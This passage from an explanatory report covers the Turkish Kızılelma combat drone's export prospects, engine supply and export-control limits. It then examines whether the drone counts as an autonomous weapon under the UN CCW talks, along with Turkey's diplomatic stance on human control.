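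Still, Indonesia's interest seems genuine. In August 2026 its ambassador in Ankara, Achmad Rizal Purnama, said it planned to buy both the Kaan and the Kızılelma, according to Yeni Akit's *'Sadece Kaan ve Kızılelma ile olmaz bu iş' diyen Endonezya* (2026). A defence ministry spokesman, Brigadier General Frega Wenas, has said the reasons for buying Baykar's drones in general are that they suit Indonesian conditions, that they are relatively cheap, and that Presidents Prabowo and Erdoğan get on well (Antara News' *Brigjen Frega Wenas drone buatan Turki cocok dipakai di Indonesia*). The price argument may not hold for a jet. Indonesia's M-346F order adds a military reason. It could pair the two aircraft, since a Kızılelma took orders from the crew of an M-346 in the K-SWARM trial.

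On 1 December 2026 Prabowo met Haluk Görgün, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, in Jakarta. Görgün wrote afterwards that they had discussed joint production and technology. His remarks in Antara News' *Indonesia, Turkiye discuss defense production, technology cooperation* (2026) do not mention the Kızılelma. Deliveries in 2028 look unlikely unless the ministry signs and funds a contract in 2027.

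### LBA Systems and the European market

In Europe, Baykar sells through LBA Systems, an Italian-based joint venture owned equally by Baykar and Leonardo. The companies announced their partnership on 6 March 2025 and set up the venture that June. Leonardo is one of Europe's largest makers of radars, sensors and military electronics, but it had no armed drone comparable to Baykar's. The venture gives Leonardo finished aircraft to fit with its equipment, so it doesn't have to spend years developing a new airframe.

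Baykar gets a partner that European defence ministries already buy from and that knows how to certify aircraft under European rules. A drone without certification can usually fly only in airspace closed to other traffic, which limits training. Baykar also bought the Italian aircraft maker Piaggio Aerospace in 2025, so it has a factory in the European Union.

An Italian base does not remove every barrier to European sales. The EU's SAFE programme lends member states up to €150 billion for joint arms purchases, but at least 65% of the cost of a weapon's components must come from the EU, Ukraine or a few associated countries such as Norway. The Kızılelma's Ukrainian engine would count towards that share, but its Turkish radar and sensors would not, unless Leonardo replaced them. For large drones, the manufacturer must also be able to change the design without permission from a country outside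 that group. Baykar would therefore have to give up much of its control over the design before European governments could buy the aircraft with these loans. They could still buy it with their own money, but none has announced an order.

### Pakistan and the GCAP fighter

Pakistan is the buyer the press mentions most often after Indonesia. It already flies the TB2 and the Akıncı, and according to press reports its air force wants the Kızılelma to fly alongside its crewed fighters, and Pakistan might build some itself. In February 2026 the Times of Islamabad wrote that Pakistan was moving towards local manufacture. Quwa, which follows the Pakistani air force closely, was more careful, asking in a May podcast, "Is the PAF Planning to Buy the Bayraktar Kızılelma?" Neither Baykar nor the Pakistani government has announced an order. Pakistan's links with Baykar make a purchase plausible but do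 not show that negotiations have got far.

Analysts suggested in March 2025 that the Kızılelma could find a European role as the uncrewed wingman to the crewed fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing for the mid-2030s under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). They pointed to Leonardo, which is both Baykar's partner and Italy's main company in GCAP. The M-346 trial has since made the idea a little more credible. But Leonardo does not choose equipment for the three governments, and Britain and Japan have their own aircraft industries that would want the work. All three countries would also have to allow a Turkish-designed aircraft to exchange secret data with the fighter.

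### Engines from a country at war

Every Kızılelma flown so far has used an engine from Ivchenko-Progress, a Ukrainian design bureau in Zaporizhzhia. Motor Sich, the factory that traditionally builds the bureau's designs, is in the same city, which Russia has bombed repeatedly. Baykar signed its engine agreements in November 2021, three months before the full-scale invasion. Ukraine has since supplied enough engines for five prototypes and a handful of production aircraft. Large-scale production would be harder to supply, because a strike on one workshop could stop deliveries for months, and Ukraine's own forces need the same engineers and machine tools.

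A twin-engined version would double the demand. Sixty single-engined aircraft need 60 engines plus spares, while 60 of the Kızılelma-C would need 120.

An engine supplier's government can also block a sale. In 2018 Pakistan ordered 30 Turkish T129 attack helicopters, whose engines contain American technology. The United States withheld the export licence for the engines, and the sale collapsed. Ukraine is friendlier to Baykar, which has been building a factory near Kyiv, but it would have similar control over where its engines are exported. That might be a problem for a customer with close ties to Russia.

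Turkey wants to replace the Ukrainian engines with its own. In October 2026, *Kizilelma* (Δημητράτος, 2026) reported that the aircraft would soon receive a Turkish-made engine. It would most likely come from TEI, the country's main aircraft engine maker, which is developing the TF6000 and a version with an afterburner, the TF10000. These would produce 6,000 and 10,000 pounds of thrust (about 27 and 44 kilonewtons), roughly matching the Ukrainian AI-322F.

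A new engine that matches the thrust may still need a different flow of air from the intakes, and it has its own mountings, control software and electrical generator. Engineers have to run it for thousands of hours on the ground to learn how its parts wear, and then repeat much of the flight testing. In 2024 Baykar expected to have several engine types available by 2029 or 2030. If that is right, aircraft delivered to Indonesia in 2028 would still have Ukrainian engines.

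### Sanctions and export controls

In December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency because Turkey had bought the S-400 air-defence system from Russia. The sanctions bar American export licences for goods and technology going to the agency and restrict its access to loans. Al-Monitor describes them as the chief example of the Western restrictions that pushed Turkey to make more of its own weapons. President Trump suggested in September 2025 that he might lift the sanctions soon, but they were still in force at the end of that year.

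The sanctions do not name Baykar or punish countries that buy its aircraft, so their effect on Kızılelma exports is indirect. They make American parts harder to obtain for any project that runs through the agency. Baykar has faced a similar problem before. It had to switch to a Turkish camera for the TB2 after Canada stopped exports of the original in 2020, following Azerbaijan's use of the drone in Nagorno-Karabakh. The Kızılelma's radar and main sensors have been Turkish from the start, but Baykar has not disclosed whether the aircraft contains smaller American parts, such as chips, whose resale would require Washington's approval.

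Under a 2004 Turkish law, a company needs a licence from the defence ministry to export weapons, and the ministry consults the foreign ministry. The buyer normally has to certify who will use the equipment. Turkey has not joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which obliges its members to assess whether exported weapons could be used in serious violations of humanitarian law. Licensing therefore depends largely on Turkish foreign policy, and Ankara has strong reasons to approve sales to Indonesia and Pakistan. If LBA Systems built the aircraft in Italy, the Italian government would also have to approve each export.

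The Missile Technology Control Regime sets a stricter standard. It is an agreement among 35 countries, including Turkey, to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its most restricted group, Category I, covers any drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Range is measured one way, and members must account for trade-offs between payload and fuel. The Kızılelma far exceeds both thresholds, with a payload of 1,500 kilograms and a one-way range of about 1,850 kilometres, twice its combat radius of 500 nautical miles (926 kilometres). The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, well below the payload threshold.

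The members have agreed to a "strong presumption" that they will refuse to export Category I aircraft. They may make rare exceptions if the buyer's government gives binding assurances about how it will use the aircraft, which a company such as Republikorp cannot give. Under the guidelines, members should not export production facilities for Category I systems at all. That rule would allow an Indonesian maintenance centre, but probably not a Kızılelma production line.

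The regime is voluntary, however, and each government interprets it for itself. Turkey has already exported the Akıncı, which also carries about 1,500 kilograms over long distances, and has agreed to production abroad. The United States has loosened its reading of the rules to sell more large drones. The regime is therefore unlikely to stop a sale that Turkey wants, though it gives other members grounds to object and could make Italy more cautious about building the jet for export.

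### The target of 100 aircraft a year

In December 2026, at a conference held by Turkish Aerospace, Selçuk Bayraktar said that Baykar aims to build 100 Kızılelmas a year. A second article with the short title *Kizilelma* (Δημητράτος, 2026) puts Baykar's current annual output at 250 TB2s and 60 Akıncıs, but gives no date for reaching the new target. Baykar had delivered three Kızılelmas by then. In October 2024, Bayraktar expected more than ten to be flying in 2026. The five prototypes and five known production aircraft come close to that if all of them fly.

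The Akıncı is the best comparison. It entered service in August 2021, so Baykar took about five years to reach 60 a year with a propeller aircraft whose engines were easier to obtain. At a similar pace, Kızılelma production would not reach 100 a year until the 2030s. Baykar would then need at least 100 jet engines a year from Zaporizhzhia or from a Turkish factory that has yet to start series production. It would also need far more customers, because at that rate it would complete all 60 aircraft in the Indonesian agreement, including options, in just over seven months.

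## How does it bear on rules for autonomous weapons?

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Baykar delivered the first three Kızılelmas on 19 November 2026, while the treaty's members were meeting there to decide whether to start writing rules for autonomous weapons. Whether any such rules would cover the Kızılelma depends on what its software can do without an operator, which Baykar has not disclosed.

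### Is it an autonomous weapon?

The US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon, which Sözübir (2021) quotes in *UAV Autonomy in Turkey and Around the World*, covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. It includes systems that an operator supervises and can stop. The CCW's group of government experts used a similar test in its draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). A weapon is autonomous under that test if it "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person has set the target's characteristics in advance.

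The group agreed on a final version in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that members understood the text to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation chosen by the people planning an attack and a class of targets. On this understanding, a system that itself decides which objects in a class to attack is an autonomous weapon.

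For the Kızılelma, the answer depends on the most its software can do without a person:

| Most the software can do | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|
| Fire at an aircraft an operator has picked, once the operator approves | No |
| Finish that attack after the radio link fails | Probably not, since a person chose the target |
| Attack a formation an operator has picked, in an order it works out itself | Probably not |
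| Pick a target and fire unless a supervisor stops it | Yes |
| Attack any aircraft of a given type within an area | Yes |
| Pick new targets after the link fails | Yes |

The Gökdoğan missile's seeker does not change the answer, because an operator or the aircraft's software chooses the target before launch.

Baykar's tests do not show which row applies, because people had chosen the targets beforehand and Baykar did not disclose who ordered the shots. The aircraft's sensors do not show this either. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes autonomous weapons as finding targets from camera images, radar signatures and heat shapes. The Kızılelma can collect all of these, but so can a crewed fighter.

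A test of capability is also hard to check from outside. An air force could truthfully say that its operators approve every shot, but the aircraft would still count as an autonomous weapon if its software had a mode that let it fire without their approval. Baykar could add or remove such a mode in a software update without visibly changing the aircraft.

### Why air combat is a hard case

One argument for letting the software fire is speed. Sözübir, a Turkish gendarmerie officer who commands drone missions, points out that air defence can require faster reactions than a human operator can manage. The American Patriot system therefore has one mode in which an operator must authorise each launch and another in which the system fires unless the operator stops it.

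How well this argument fits the Kızılelma depends on distance. A missile flying at 900 metres per second towards a jet approaching at 250 closes a 40-kilometre gap in about 35 seconds. Sending the radar picture to a ground station by satellite and sending an order back takes about half a second, plus processing time. An operator watching one aircraft therefore has time to approve a long-range shot. At 10 kilometres the missile arrives in about nine seconds, and an operator responsible for several aircraft will probably be too late.

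Jamming is a better reason to delegate the decision to fire, since a Kızılelma that needs approval for every shot cannot fire once it loses its link. One compromise would let an aircraft that has lost contact manoeuvre, use decoys and fly home, but not fire. Some missions would fail and some aircraft would be lost, but with no pilot aboard, the case for shooting in self-defence is weaker than it is for a crewed fighter.

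Targets in air combat are also easier to tell from civilians than targets in most other uses of autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, carry a much lower risk of hitting something civilian. A civilian bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers for a while and be back in ordinary use when the weapon strikes. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to ban those that target people. A fighter jet is military by nature, so a Kızılelma that attacked only fighters would be one of the easier autonomous weapons to justify.

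Identifying an aircraft by radar is difficult because a person or software has to infer what it is from an echo. Airliners normally broadcast their identity by transponder and follow known routes, but transponders can fail. Some military aircraft are also converted airliners, such as Turkey's E-7 radar plane, a modified Boeing 737.

People make these mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it as climbing. In January 2020 an Iranian missile operator shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176. An Iranian commander said the operator had been unable to reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. The Vincennes case supports the argument for delegation,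 since the computer's data were more accurate than the belief the crew acted on. The Tehran case is a reason not to let any person or software fire because contact with commanders has been lost.

Shooting down an aircraft may be a mistake even when it has been correctly identified as military. In November 2015 a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber that, by Turkey's account, had spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. Turkey said it had not known the jet's nationality. Russia denied that the bomber had crossed the border and imposed trade sanctions, and for some weeks a wider conflict between Russia and a NATO member seemed possible. Software that applied a rule about border crossings could not account for such consequences unless someone had foreseen them when writing the rule.

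### The same jet over land

The same Kızılelma can carry air-to-air missiles or bombs, and two basic rules of war are harder to follow when attacking targets on the ground than in the air. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software might estimate how many people are near a building, but whether their deaths would be excessive depends on what destroying the building would achieve, which can change within hours. A commander can make that judgement before take-off for a fixed target such as a bunker, but doing so is much harder for vehicles that the aircraft will find for itself.

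The limits in the December 2025 draft could separate the easier missions from the harder ones. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. For the Kızılelma, that might mean attacking only fighters, inside one patrol zone, for one hour, with two missiles. States should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon should be able to deactivate itself. A jammed aircraft could meet the self-deactivation condition if its permission to fire expired automatically.

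Another clause would have stopped a system from significantly changing its own mission limits without a human. This would matter for an aircraft whose maker promises fleets that divide tasks among themselves. But the final report of September 2026 omitted the clause. France and Norway listed the subject among the report's gaps the following week, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

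### Do machines already decide to strike?

In March 2026 the drone warfare researcher Federico Borsari told Rudaw (*AI still not making kill decisions in drone warfare*) that AI still helps people choose targets and has not replaced them. He said a human remains "in or on the loop" when a force decides to attack or abort. He added that the United States, Israel and Russia use AI in their drones, but that no country has publicly demonstrated a fully autonomous decision to kill. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), a Transformer commentary on the UN talks, nevertheless says autonomous weapons are in use on the battlefield in Ukraine.

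Much of this disagreement is probably about words. A human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, but the machine does not wait for approval to fire. Borsari counts that as human involvement, whereas the American definition counts the same system as an autonomous weapon. By that definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades, because the Patriot and the Phalanx gun on warships can both fire with only human supervision. Those systems mostly shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft near what they protect. A Kızılelma with the same freedom could attack targets hundreds of kilometres from its base.

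The best-known claim that a machine attacked people on its own also concerns a Turkish drone. The Kargu-2, made by STM, is a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters the year before. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to their operator. It presented evidence that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya, but it did not establish that one had chosen its own target there or killed anyone. STM's chief executive later said the drone could not attack unless an operator gave the order. Five years later the incident is still unresolved, partly because investigators cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether it was operating autonomously.

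There seems to be little published criticism of the Kızılelma by name. Campaigners have focused on autonomous weapons as a class and on the governments that resist a treaty.

### Turkey's position

Turkey has supported talks under the CCW from the start but has resisted a treaty as the outcome. In *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Çarıkçı, 2014), its ambassador asked for another round of informal expert meetings. Ten years later, Turkey's *Working Paper* (Türkiye, 2024) called the CCW "the right forum" and endorsed the responsible use of military AI. In a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, Turkey went a little further and promised "meaningful human control" over AI, including in the military (Türkiye, 2025).

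Turkey made its most detailed statement on 4 September 2026, hours before the expert group adopted its final report. The automatically generated United Nations transcript does not name the Turkish delegate. She said that Turkey would join the consensus but did not want the group's work to lead to a binding treaty or become the foundation of one. In Turkey's reading, references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

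The delegate added that the text allows autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is uncontroversial, but self-protection could mean releasing flares or shooting down a fighter that has just fired at the aircraft, and she did not say which. On the second reading, Turkey would have reserved the right to let a Kızılelma kill a pilot without a human approving that attack. The delegate may not have intended this, but her statement does not rule it out.

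She also said that Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of that protocol requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Turkey said each state should carry out such reviews according to its own obligations, which leaves the Turkish government to decide what legal review, if any, the Kızılelma needs.

Turkey's votes in New York fit this caution. On 2 December 2024 it abstained on the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a resolution that passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, as it had on the first such resolution a year earlier. The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, and Turkey's preference for working through the CCW in Geneva may explain its vote. CCW decisions need consensus, so any member can block a rule it dislikes, while the General Assembly decides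 by majority. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). That article does not list how each country voted.

### The push for a treaty and the November decision

In September 2025, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members but not Turkey, declared that the draft was ready for formal negotiations. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the British group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, argued that the laws of war depend on people having a meaningful role in decisions to use force. The group regretted that the draft did not ban weapons that target people, but thought that this was unlikely to change soon and that states should negotiate anyway.

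Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. The campaign wants a treaty that bans some of these weapons and regulates the rest, so that people keep control over the use of force.

Opponents of an early treaty make two main arguments. Russia says that existing law already covers these weapons and that states should choose their own methods of human control. Singapore, which is more sympathetic to binding rules, warned in September 2026 that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries that make the most capable systems stayed out. That objection is serious, and Turkey is becoming one of those countries. But a treaty can also affect states that don't join, through the demands of their customers and partners.

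By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, including a majority of CCW members (70 of 128). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also describes how references to predictability, reliability and traceability were dropped from the final expert report to reach consensus. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weaker wording. Traceability would have been useful for the Kızılelma, since it means being able to reconstruct why a system attacked what it did.

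In the early hours of 21 November 2026, two days after the Kızılelma delivery, the member states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it set no clear path to a legally binding treaty. AFP reported that most states had favoured a binding agreement, but that countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to restrict themselves.

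No public account describes a distinct Turkish role in the November decision. The decision required consensus, so Turkey evidently chose not to block it. That is consistent with Turkey's September statement, because an "instrument" could still be a political declaration.

If the result is a binding protocol, it will bind only the states that join. Turkey could stay out, but some of the countries most closely involved with the Kızılelma might join. Italy, where Baykar's joint venture with Leonardo is based, and Pakistan, a possible buyer, were among the 42 states that wanted negotiations. Indonesia voted for the 2024 resolution. Any of them that joined would have to ensure its own aircraft complied, and might ask Baykar for software that prevents the aircraft from firing without an operator's approval. Baykar could probably supply it, but the customer would want to inspect the code to be sure.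 In September, the Turkish delegate said that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code.
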